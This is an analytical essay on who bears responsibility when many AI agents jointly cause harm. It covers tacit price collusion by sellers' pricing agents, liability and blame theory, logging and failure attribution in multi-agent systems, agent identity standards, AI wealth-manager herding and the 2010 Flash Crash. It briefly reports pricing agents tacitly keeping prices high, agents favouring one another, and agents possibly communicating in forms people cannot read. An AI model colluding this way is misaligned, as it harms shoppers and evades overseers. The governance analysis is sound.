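*Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) finds that firms may pay less when each is charged for the whole group's pollution than when each is charged only for its own. This can happen if the regulator raises the rate when pollution is above the target and lowers it when pollution is below, the rate adjusts quickly, and firms are patient. Each firm then has a reason to pollute less to bring the rate down, and the reason is stronger if it pays on everyone's pollution. Governments have tried milder group charges. Under Florida's Everglades Forever Act, for example, a land tax rises if total phosphorus doesn't fall enough.

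Karp also notes that the charge works only if each firm realises that its own conduct affects the total. Ten sellers or the farms in one valley may realise this, but car drivers don't, and neither do the people behind the agents on Moltbook, who would treat the charge as a fixed cost of being there.

The charge may also fail to motivate small sellers, because they may be unable to pay it in full. Suppose no seller can pay more than 50. If the others do nothing, a seller owes 100, or 90 if it acts. It pays only 50 either way, so acting saves it nothing. If at least five others have acted, it can pay its whole bill, and acting saves it 10. The same charge can therefore lead all ten sellers to act or none, depending on what they expect of one another. A seller that can pay less than 3 won't act whatever the others do. Compulsory insurance would make money available for refunds, but customers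 would have little reason to be careful unless the insurer checked how each one sets up its agent.

The most serious doubt is whether each seller can reduce the harm by 10 on its own. If one seller's restraint makes no difference while nine others keep prices high, even a full charge gives it no reason to go first. Suppose the harm stays at 100 until six sellers act and then vanishes. A seller that acts alone spends 3 and saves nothing, while a seller that acts when exactly five others do spends 3 and saves 100. The sellers need some way to coordinate, which a charge alone doesn't provide, and competition law makes rivals nervous about meeting to discuss prices. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied the threat of a group charge that would take effect if voluntary measures failed. They found that whether the good outcome is the only stable one depends on the design of the charge and whether the regulator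 can apply it retroactively.

### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

Now suppose the marketplace company can act too. A control, such as a limit on how quickly prices move together, would cost 12 and remove 90 of the harm. The net gain would be 78, compared with 70 if all ten sellers act instead. The sellers should then do nothing more, because they would spend 30 to remove the last 10.

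The legal scholar Guido Calabresi calls the party in the platform's position the cheapest cost avoider. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) contrasts its approach with the American judge Learned Hand's test, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A court with perfect information could apply Hand's test to the marketplace and find all ten sellers negligent, because each failed to spend 3 to prevent 10 in harm, even though none had broken an existing rule. But no court is likely to have those numbers. Hirschoff and Calabresi would have the court ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party then pays for the harm, which gives it a strong incentive to make the comparison itself.

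| Who pays for the harm | What the payer saves by acting | What acting costs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seller, because none was negligent | 0 | 3 | No seller acts, and shoppers bear 100 |
| Ten sellers in equal shares | 1 | 3 | No seller acts, but shoppers get refunds |
| Each seller for the whole harm | 10 | 3 | All ten act, for a net gain of 70 |
| The platform for the whole harm | 90 | 12 | The platform acts, for a net gain of 78 |

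A platform that bears none of the harm has no reason to buy the control, even if it would save everyone together more than it costs, and the platform's commission may give it a reason not to. Making the platform liable for all the harm gives it a reason to buy the control. It also avoids Holmström's result, because the liability doesn't have to be divided among several parties.

The ranking depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the control cost 25 instead of 12, the sellers' remedy would be cheaper. A liable platform would still buy the control, since 25 is much less than 90, and the sellers would have no reason to offer their remedy unless the platform's terms required them to. The cheapest cost avoider can also change as technology changes, and a statute that names one party will be slow to adapt. The open setting has no platform that a statute could make liable.

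### Too little blame or too much

Economists ask which rule prevents the most harm at the least cost. Many people would object that it is unfair to make a company pay for harm when it did nothing wrong. That objection is about blame, and philosophers have argued for decades about who is to blame when many people contribute to one bad result.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of Britain's National Health Service, which gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients because of mistakes by doctors, managers and politicians over many years. Each person's share of the blame might be small, because each contributed little, worked under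 pressure and understood only part of what was happening. The total blame may still be far too small for what the patients suffered.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the sellers' case than in the blood scandal, where the inquiry found real mistakes. Each seller's share may be zero, and if so, the total for all ten is also zero.

Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The term became common in debates about machines that learn, because the people who build and use them cannot fully control or predict what the machines do. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues instead that there is too much responsibility. He separates blame from what he calls answerability, the duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm that they caused and had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything that duty required.

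Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had every reason to avoid hitting the child, so he now has a reason to face the parents, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. With an AI system, engineers, testers, compliance staff and users may all be answerable in this way.

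This is persuasive about the lorry driver, but it does little for the shoppers. Ten sellers could each truthfully explain that they had told an agent to maximise profit and had watched it do so, and the shoppers would still have no refund. Kiener himself distinguishes answerability from a duty to compensate, and someone who took due care can still avoid that duty.

His second condition helps explain the responsibility gap in the marketplace, which exists partly because people haven't assigned the relevant duties. Drivers have a duty to guard against accidents because everyone knows that duty comes with driving. It's not clear that selling blenders comes with a comparable duty, since sellers have always been free to look at a rival's price and match it. A law or a marketplace's terms could create one, for instance by requiring sellers to check whether their agents punish price cuts. Sellers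 who then caused an overcharge would at least have to account for what they had done to prevent it.

### Whether the agents form a group that can be responsible

Another response, when each person's share of responsibility is small, is to hold the whole group responsible. Storrs-Fox thinks that the British state was fully to blame for the blood scandal even if no individual was. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory of group agency, similarly says that a company can be liable even when none of its staff is.

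According to List, any agent, whether a person, a company or a machine, must have some representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd moving through a square isn't an agent, even though it may form striking patterns.

The ten pricing agents come closer than a crowd does to meeting List's conditions. If one of them cuts its price, the others respond in a way that tends to bring prices back up, which looks a little like pursuing a goal. But this response results from ten separate goals. No agent is trying to raise the group's profit, and each would ruin the other nine if that were more profitable for it. They have no common plan and no way to make decisions together. How List's conditions apply to borderline cases is debatable, but on a natural reading the sellers' agents fail them, while a team of agents that one company has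 organised around one task might pass.

Even a group that passes may not be blameworthy. Storrs-Fox argues that a group of people and AI agents is to blame for an action only if it could apply some grasp of morality to it, and that today's AI agents probably have no such grasp. The group can therefore be to blame only if its people play a suitable part in the action. On this argument, a firm might become less blameworthy by removing its staff from every pricing decision. Storrs-Fox takes this as a reason to put people in the right places. It is also a reason not to let compensation depend on blame, because a firm could otherwise reduce what it owes by automating.

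List asks whether we should treat harm from AI systems like an avalanche, for which nobody is liable, or find a way to close the responsibility gap. Nobody owns an avalanche or profits from it, but the sellers chose to use pricing agents and kept the extra profit. That seems a good enough reason to make somebody pay, even if nobody deserves blame.

### A theorem that says responsibility can't be divided

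*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a mathematical proof that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no acceptable division of responsibility exists, and that extra audits or oversight boards can't restore one. If the proof applies to real systems, much of the effort to find the responsible party is futile.

They require an acceptable division to satisfy four axioms:

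- **Attributability:** only someone whose action affected the outcome can have a share of the responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome as they could judge it when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share must exceed some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to exactly 1.

The proof concerns a feedback loop of people and AI agents, each reacting to the others. An agent's autonomy here is the product of two fractions, one for how much of its conduct its human supervisor would not approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability axiom then limits each member's share of responsibility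 to 1 − Λ, so the shares in a loop of n members add up to at most n(1 − Λ). When Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, that total is below 1 and the completeness axiom fails.

One example is a trading firm with a loop of three members. With Λ at 0.621, their shares can add up to as much as 1.137, so all of the responsibility can be assigned. If Λ rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to only 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility remains unassigned.

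The foreseeability axiom is the weakest part of this approach. It conflicts with the completeness axiom even in an ordinary road accident with no AI involved. Suppose one driver is the only party involved, and sets off knowing there is a one in a thousand chance of hitting someone, and does. The foreseeability axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.001, while completeness requires it to be 1. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable at all, and don't scale a defendant's share to the probability of harm.

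It is also doubtful that autonomous agents make outcomes unforeseeable. A seller who has read the experiments by Fish and colleagues can expect two profit-maximising agents to keep prices up, even if the seller can't predict what either will charge on a given day. An intermediate step in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes how likely the outcome was to begin with, but their final limit of 1 − Λ leaves it out.

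The theorem applies only to loops that contain at least one person. It doesn't cover ten agents that reprice against one another without human involvement, and the paper classes systems without such mixed loops as governable however autonomous the agents are. On that view, a firm could restore accountability by taking people out of the loop, which is surely the wrong lesson. The theorem also assumes that the loop settles into a single stable state, so it doesn't cover runaway feedback, which may occur in a market crash.

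The theorem also assumes that nobody outside the loop can affect its outcome. But the marketplace company writes the rules under which the agents react to one another, and it can suspend every agent. Including the company in the model adds a party that has a real effect on prices and may foresee them better than any seller does.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, and it held in every one. They acknowledge that this only checks the consistency of their calculations and that someone still has to measure autonomy in real deployments. They also accept that the result depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. The impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They cite joint and several liability as a precedent for holding several parties collectively liable.

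Like Holmström's theorem, this one limits rules that divide a fixed total. Segerson's charge makes each of ten sellers liable for the whole harm, so the charges add up to ten times the harm and the completeness axiom doesn't apply. A law that made the marketplace company pay for overcharges because the company could prevent them most cheaply would not be based on anyone's share of the blame either.

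## Who is able to see a collective harm forming and trace it afterwards?

A marketplace company can't prevent an overcharge it hasn't noticed, and a court can't make ten sellers share the cost until someone shows that those ten took part. Noticing the overcharge and showing who took part both depend on records, and developers, deployers, platform operators and regulators each keep different ones.

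### What each party's records contain

What a model developer can see depends on how its customers run the model. If the sellers' agents send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can log every prompt and reply from all its customers. It might notice that six blender sellers are using its model with nearly the same instructions. But it couldn't tell from its logs what shoppers did next, or anything about the four sellers who use another company's model. If a seller downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no log. DeepSeek-R1, which Keppo and colleagues used in their pricing simulations, is an open-weight model.

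Testing a model before release doesn't fill the gap, because tests of one model's tendency to collude can't detect behaviour that arises only when models interact, as Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The brief cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The experiment was about deliberate misuse rather than unplanned harm, but neither developer would have had a log of the whole exchange, because the models come from different companies and Llama 2 is open-weight.

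A deployer has the fullest record of its own agent. The execution trace can include the agent's instructions, the information it received, the tools it used, the results and any notes it wrote. Fish and colleagues learned from such notes that their pricing agents were trying to avoid price wars. A seller has no such record for the other nine agents, and its own trace may be incomplete if its agent delegates work. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not know which agents further down the chain were working on its behalf.

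The platform operator's records of prices, sales and messages cover only its own system, and they include an agent's reasoning only if its terms require sellers to disclose it. If some of the ten sellers also trade on a second marketplace, their agents may learn there to match every price cut, and the first marketplace's operator will see only the resulting prices.

Regulators mostly see what companies report to them. In the EU, according to Nugteren, reports about models and reports about the systems built on them go to different authorities, and each company can describe only what is in its own logs. No authority receives a full account of how the agents interacted. Financial regulators are not much further ahead. Elmerdata's *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* reports that in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, described its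 members' monitoring of AI as at an early stage.

Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice a collective harm. Nugteren wants regulators to accept reports from users and researchers, because some patterns show up only across many companies. Academic economists found the rise in German petrol margins, but they could do so only because the state was already collecting the prices.

### Finding the agent and the step

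When agents delegate to one another, an investigator needs a record of each hand-off. Anita Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Much of the technology exists. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has published standard formats for recording what agents do and which tools they call, but no law yet requires companies to use these formats at every hand-off.

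A failure is easier to trace when the log records what each agent received as well as what it produced, though this takes more space and reveals more. If an agent reports a wrong stock figure, it appears to be at fault unless the log shows that another agent supplied the figure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested the effect of fuller records on 220 failed runs of three agent systems. An AI investigator with complete records found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

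These scores build on *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to identify the same agents and steps. It did best at identifying the agent when given the whole log at once, and was right in 53.5% of cases. It did best at identifying the step when shown one entry at a time until it spotted a mistake, but was right in only 14.2%. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step.

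Newer tools do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step in a log to the later steps that used its results. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one's effects forward and its sources backward, and picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed.

| Test | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
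| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures with complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, the same 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues used | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 300 failures with a planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from better models. When Deng and colleagues gave a 2026 model the whole log at once, as in the original experiment, it identified the right agent in 62.5% of cases. The last row of the table is an easier test because each failure has a single known cause. *ReCast* (2026) explains that researchers created these failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed.

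Real failures often don't have a single cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies that doubt whether it makes sense to label one step as the cause. It also warns that the position of the labelled step in the log can distort a tool's scores, so a tool should have to beat a simple guess based on position. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces test cases in which experts can disagree about the cause.

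Collective harm is harder still to trace, because these tools look for a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues define this as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, they choose the earliest. The ten sellers' agents made no such mistake, so even a perfect tool would find nothing. In a German town with two petrol stations, each station's decision to adopt pricing software might count as decisive. Under the definition, the fault would then lie with whichever station adopted it first, which seems arbitrary.

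Chen and colleagues use a definition that suits collective harm better. When one agent makes a mistake and another agent fails in its job of catching it, they attribute the failure to the second agent. If the marketplace company had accepted a duty to look for matched price rises, an investigator could identify the day it should have noticed them, even though no seller's decision explains them.

### Connecting agents to people

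When no single agent is at fault, an investigator needs at least a list of everyone who took part. The marketplace has one because it pays the sellers. In other settings, such a list may be of very little use.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the best-known example. When researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to its database in early 2026, they found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person. Within a week, the number of agents had passed 1.6 million (Fortune, 2026). Some of the 17,000 owners may not be traceable, since their records held email addresses and social media names, which don't always lead to a real person.

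This affects early detection as well as blame. If 1,000 agents on Moltbook suddenly promote the same investment, the agents of 1,000 different people may have converged, or a dozen people may have 88 agents each. The two cases call for quite different responses, and counting the agents doesn't show which has happened.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on the problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outline a project to give each agent its own identity, link it to the user who delegated authority to it, and record its actions under that identity. They also ask how to make these logs tamper-proof and link each action to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The proposal builds on standards such as OAuth, which lets people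 give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST staff returned to the subject on the agency's blog. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future* in August, and Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments in November.

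The first phase would cover agents inside businesses, where a company can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Starting there is sensible, but it means dealing first with the agents whose identities are least in doubt and postponing cases like Moltbook.

### Noticing a pattern early

An interaction graph shows each agent as a point and each message, payment or hand-off between two agents as a line. A platform operator could use one to find agents that deal mostly with each other, like the pair in Huang and colleagues' simulation that favoured each other in the queue for computing time. The ten pricing agents never communicate, so a graph of their messages would have no lines. The marketplace would have to draw a line whenever one agent's price changes regularly follow another's.

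The marketplace could also look for prices that move together, but prices set independently can do that too. If the factory that makes the blenders raises its price, all ten sellers will probably raise theirs within days. Margins are more informative than prices, but a marketplace usually doesn't know what its sellers pay for their stock. The German petrol stations suggest another sign, which a marketplace can check for without knowing anyone's costs: sellers increasingly match price cuts immediately.

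### A model of AI wealth managers

A pattern is harder to spot when the records are private and spread across many firms. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) studies this problem in a simulation of AI agents that manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 American stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the agents sell when the market becomes more volatile. Three in ten halve their client's holdings once the client has lost 15%. Both rules protect the client, but they can make many agents sell at once.

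The agents follow simple formulas and don't run on language models, though Kohli uses studies of real models to set how far their views agree. The average correlation between two agents' views, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, is

ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

Here h is the share of variation in an agent's view that comes from its own client's circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. Of the remaining variation, c is the share common to all models, set at 0.48. H, the sum of the squared market shares, measures how concentrated the market for models is. It equals 0.66 because one provider had about 80% of chatbot use in September 2026. These values give a ρ of about 0.49.

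When there are many clients, the number of independent decision-makers is roughly 1/ρ, or about two, so a million clients would have views about as varied as those of two investors. Splitting the market among a huge number of equal providers would reduce H to almost zero, but it would raise the number of independent decision-makers to at most about 3.5, because different models tend to agree.

A second formula describes how automatic selling triggers more selling. Suppose bad news lowers prices by 1%, and the automatic selling that follows lowers them by another κ%. The next round of selling lowers them by κ²%, and so on. The total percentage fall is 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1. If κ is 0.5, prices fall by 2% in total, and if κ is 0.8, they fall by 5%. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value. κ rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the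 fraction of agents that sell automatically when prices drop, how much they sell, and how far each sale moves the price.

The effect is smaller in the full simulation, where each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, so the selling dies down. Even in a harsh version where every agent follows the rules and every sale has its full effect, Kohli estimates a κ of only 0.06, which adds about 6% to the initial fall. Severe losses grow roughly with the square root of the agents' market share. Xupeng Chen (2026) reaches a more worrying result with a different model, in which the multiplier grows faster than adoption. Neither result can be checked against real trades yet, because AI agents don't manage enough money.

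The two formulas describe separate dangers. In Kohli's simulation, shared models mostly lead agents to crowd into the same individual stocks, while the risk rules cause market-wide selling. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made almost no difference to severe market-wide losses. Three changes together reduced those losses by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients: varying the risk rules between clients, spreading trades over five days, and capping the agents' trading on extreme days.

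Concentration among providers still matters if a model goes wrong. When a false signal reached only the dominant provider's agents, they pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same signal reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

So a model developer that watched for correlated opinions would be monitoring the wrong thing to detect a crash. The wealth-management firms set the risk rules, but each firm can see only its own.

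A regulator that watched ordinary volatility would also miss the problem. When agents managed 15% of the simulated market, annual volatility was 19.7%, compared with 19.5% without them. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index that combines how much the agents' total trading varies from day to day, how volatile the market is and how strongly trades move prices. In 240 simulated economies with different settings, the index from the first two and a half years predicted about 56% of the variation in severe losses over the following two and a half years. The concentration of the model market predicted none of that variation.

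### Measuring correlation without sharing client data

No firm would give its clients' trades to competitors, and privacy law might forbid it, but Kohli's method requires only a sum across firms. Each firm scales every client's net trade for the day so that a typical trade has a size of about 1, with purchases positive and sales negative, and adds up the results. A cryptographic technique called secure aggregation then combines the firms' totals without revealing any individual total.

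Suppose 1,000 clients each buy or sell one unit. If they trade independently, purchases and sales largely cancel out, and the square of the net total averages about 1,000. If they all make the same trade, it averages 1,000,000. Dividing 1,000² by the average square gives the effective number of independent decision-makers, which is about 1,000 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the correlation between each pair of clients' trades is 0.5, the average square is about 500,000, which gives about two independent decision-makers.

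The system adds random noise to the total so that nobody can work out a single client's trades from it. With ten million clients, the noise is too small to matter. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tested, the noise triggered the automatic trading limit on an extra 23 days in every hundred. The limit still reduced severe losses, but largely by slowing ordinary trading. A looser privacy setting cut the extra days to fewer than three in a hundred.

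The method also assumes that firms report honestly. Because it hides who traded, a regulator can use it to see that a herd is forming but not to identify the firms in it. That is enough to slow trading for everyone, but an investigator would still need each firm's own records to make someone pay.

### Trade secrets and false alarms

Logs good enough for an investigation contain information that companies want to keep private. A seller's prompt may be its whole pricing strategy. Sharing it with rivals could also help keep prices high, since the sellers' agents could read one another's plans. As a compromise, each seller could keep its own tamper-proof log and hand it over only after an incident. That would protect trade secrets, but nobody could use the logs to spot the harm early. A register of who owns which agent also carries risks. The Moltbook database that let Wiz count the owners also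 exposed 35,000 email addresses.

False alarms may be the larger problem on a marketplace. Suppose the marketplace monitors 10,000 groups of competing products, and agents are keeping prices too high in 100 of them. A test that catches 90% of the harmful groups and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If the marketplace suspended every agent in a flagged group, it would mostly punish honest sellers. It would do better to start with a mild response, such as limiting how often prices can change, and investigate before suspending anyone.

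Detecting and tracing a collective harm by hand would be slow. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a group of agents faster than people can intervene, and that review processes built for human speed become overloaded. Agents may also come to communicate in forms that people can't read, and a complete log would then be of little use to a human investigator.

### From one organisation to the open internet

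Collective harm is easiest to see and trace when one organisation runs every agent, because it can choose the log format, read every prompt and compare the agents' behaviour without asking anyone's permission. Many current systems are also simple. In their interviews with companies, Reid and colleagues found that customer-service systems often have only one agent active at a time, which passes on the whole conversation when it hands over. The experiments on finding responsible agents used systems like these, with one operator and fairly complete logs, so their scores are probably close to the best an investigator could achieve elsewhere.

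No one has the full record of a shared marketplace, but the operator can require sellers to help create one. It already holds the prices and sales, and it can make verified ownership and standard logs a condition of entry. American stock markets have gone further with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders across exchanges and brokers. If sellers use several marketplaces, the operators could combine totals as Kohli proposes, but they would first have to agree to do so.

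If the ten sellers trade from their own websites, nobody can impose such conditions on them except by law. Combined totals would be unreliable too, since some firms would decline to contribute and one owner could pose as many firms. A regulator or a researcher could still collect the public prices and notice that they rise together. To find out why, the regulator would have to identify each site's owner and demand the site's logs, which some sellers may not have kept.

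## How do stock exchanges divide responsibility for market-wide failures?

Stock exchanges have most of the information and controls that an investigator on the open internet would lack. They know which firms send them orders, record every order in a standard format, and can stop trading within seconds. Rival companies' software has also traded there for decades. One afternoon in 2010, these programs together produced a crash that strongly influenced the rules now dividing responsibility among brokers, exchanges and regulators.

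### The Flash Crash

The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, jointly give the official account in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Schapiro (2010), who then chaired the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow Jones index had already fallen about 1.5% by 2 p.m. that day, amid investors' worries about Greece's finances and the British election.

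At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or on how fast it could finish the sale.

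High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which alone determined how fast the program sold. If ten firms pass the same 1,000 contracts along in a minute, recorded volume rises by 10,000 and the program sells another 900, although no new buyer has appeared.

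Meanwhile, the real buyers were running out. SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) described the investigation in an October speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. He said traders had standing orders to buy about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day. That number had fallen to 15,000 by 2:40 and to roughly 1,000 about four minutes later. The price fell 5% in five minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It did this automatically whenever a chain of waiting orders would otherwise have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. During the pause traders could enter and cancel orders, but no trade could go through. Trading restarted with an auction, and the price began to recover. The timing suggests that even five seconds helped, though we can't know what would have happened without the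 pause.

Individual shares then ran short of buyers because many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy them had stopped. Some sell orders met only token bids of a cent, which dealers had posted without expecting to trade. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of soap and nappies, fell 36%, then rose by more than 25% in the next five minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

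The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, cancelled those trades. They chose the 60% threshold after the event. Anyone who had sold Procter & Gamble at its lowest price got nothing back, because a loss of 36% was below the threshold.

### Whether anyone did wrong

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote when the joint report came out that there was "no one culprit". 

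The statement *Crash Cart* (2010) points to a jittery market, a shortage of buyers and one very large automated sale, which together spread trouble from futures to shares within minutes.

The trading records mostly support him. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, across more than 15,000 accounts. It classes 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders and finds that the relationship between their trading and price movements did not change during the crash. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts over the four days, and slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, which was far too little to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. They were free to sell because nobody trading the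 E-mini was obliged to keep buying.

The share dealers who withdrew had good reasons too. SEC staff interviewed them for more than two months. According to Berman, they had hit their own limits on risk and losses, or couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real, so they stopped as a precaution. Together, these pauses left sellers with almost no buyers. Berman compared the result to a stadium, where everyone can see if the whole crowd stands or sits, but half the crowd standing makes a mess.

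Five years later, in 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing and other offences. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's complaint, his false orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell orders on the E-mini's book for part of the day of the crash, and his program changed them more than 19,000 times. He switched the program off a few minutes before the price reached its lowest point. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, agreed to pay about $38 million, and was later sentenced to a year of home confinement.

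The study by Kirilenko and colleagues can't show how much Sarao contributed to the crash, because its data include only orders that led to trades, and spoof orders are meant not to trade. But Sarao had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders probably made a fragile market worse, but the fund's sale and the shortage of buyers would have been dangerous without them.

The fund's responsibility is harder to judge. Selling $4 billion of futures with no price limit looks careless, and according to the joint report, the same company had taken more than five hours over an earlier sale of the same size, compared with about 20 minutes for this one. Yet neither agency brought a case against it. The fall in futures was therefore a mixture of fraud, arguable carelessness and ordinary trading. The collapse in individual shares is a much clearer example of collective harm, because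 it came largely from firms that pulled back from trading for sensible reasons and broke no rules.

### Duties along the path of an order

Regulators responded by giving each party that handles or can monitor an order a duty suited to its position, rather than putting one party in charge. The European Union did much the same in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since 2018.

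| Who | Duty | Main American rule | Main EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker or trading firm | Check orders before they reach an exchange | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | MiFID II, Article 17 |
| Exchange | Keep systems running, watch trading and halt it | Price-limit bands; Regulation SCI | MiFID II, Article 48 |
| Exchange and firms | Report suspicious orders | Brokers' suspicious activity reports; exchanges' referrals to the SEC | Market Abuse Regulation, Article 16 |
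| Regulator | Look across exchanges | Consolidated Audit Trail | Reports of completed trades to national authorities |

Before the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above a customer's credit limit and orders that look like mistakes, such as one for a thousand times the usual quantity. The broker must manage those controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. These requirements are the same whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language-model agent produced the order.

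This kind of filter is cheap and quick, but it checks only one customer's orders at a time. It might well have let the 6 May sale through, because the program sent its orders in pieces. The average E-mini trade that day was for about five contracts, the same as on the days before.

Article 17 of MiFID II goes further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop their systems from creating or contributing to a disorderly market. The word "contributing" makes each firm responsible for its part in disorder that no single firm caused. Sellers on an online marketplace have no such duty. But the article gives courts no method for identifying the contributors when hundreds of firms sold in the same minute, and a regulator will find it much easier to prove that a firm never tested its software than that it contributed to the disorder.

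Exchanges have the widest powers. Article 48 requires them to make members test their algorithms. Exchanges must also be able to reject faulty orders, slow the flow of messages, halt trading when prices move sharply and, in exceptional cases, cancel trades. Members must mark each order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm. In the United States, Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and the operators of some other important market systems to test the capacity of their technology, prepare for breakdowns and promptly tell the SEC about serious ones.

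The American circuit breakers for single shares began as a trial within months of the crash. Berman described the original version, which paused trading in a share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. It was triggered in about a dozen shares in its first months. Since 2013 exchanges have used price-limit bands instead. For a large company's share, the band is normally 5% either side of its average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes on every exchange, so no exchange keeps trading the share while others have paused. A separate breaker halts the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020.

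These halts can also cause harm. On 24 August 2015, when shares opened sharply lower, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, which traders couldn't easily value while some of those shares weren't trading. Berman had warned early on that price bands address erratic prices but not necessarily their cause.

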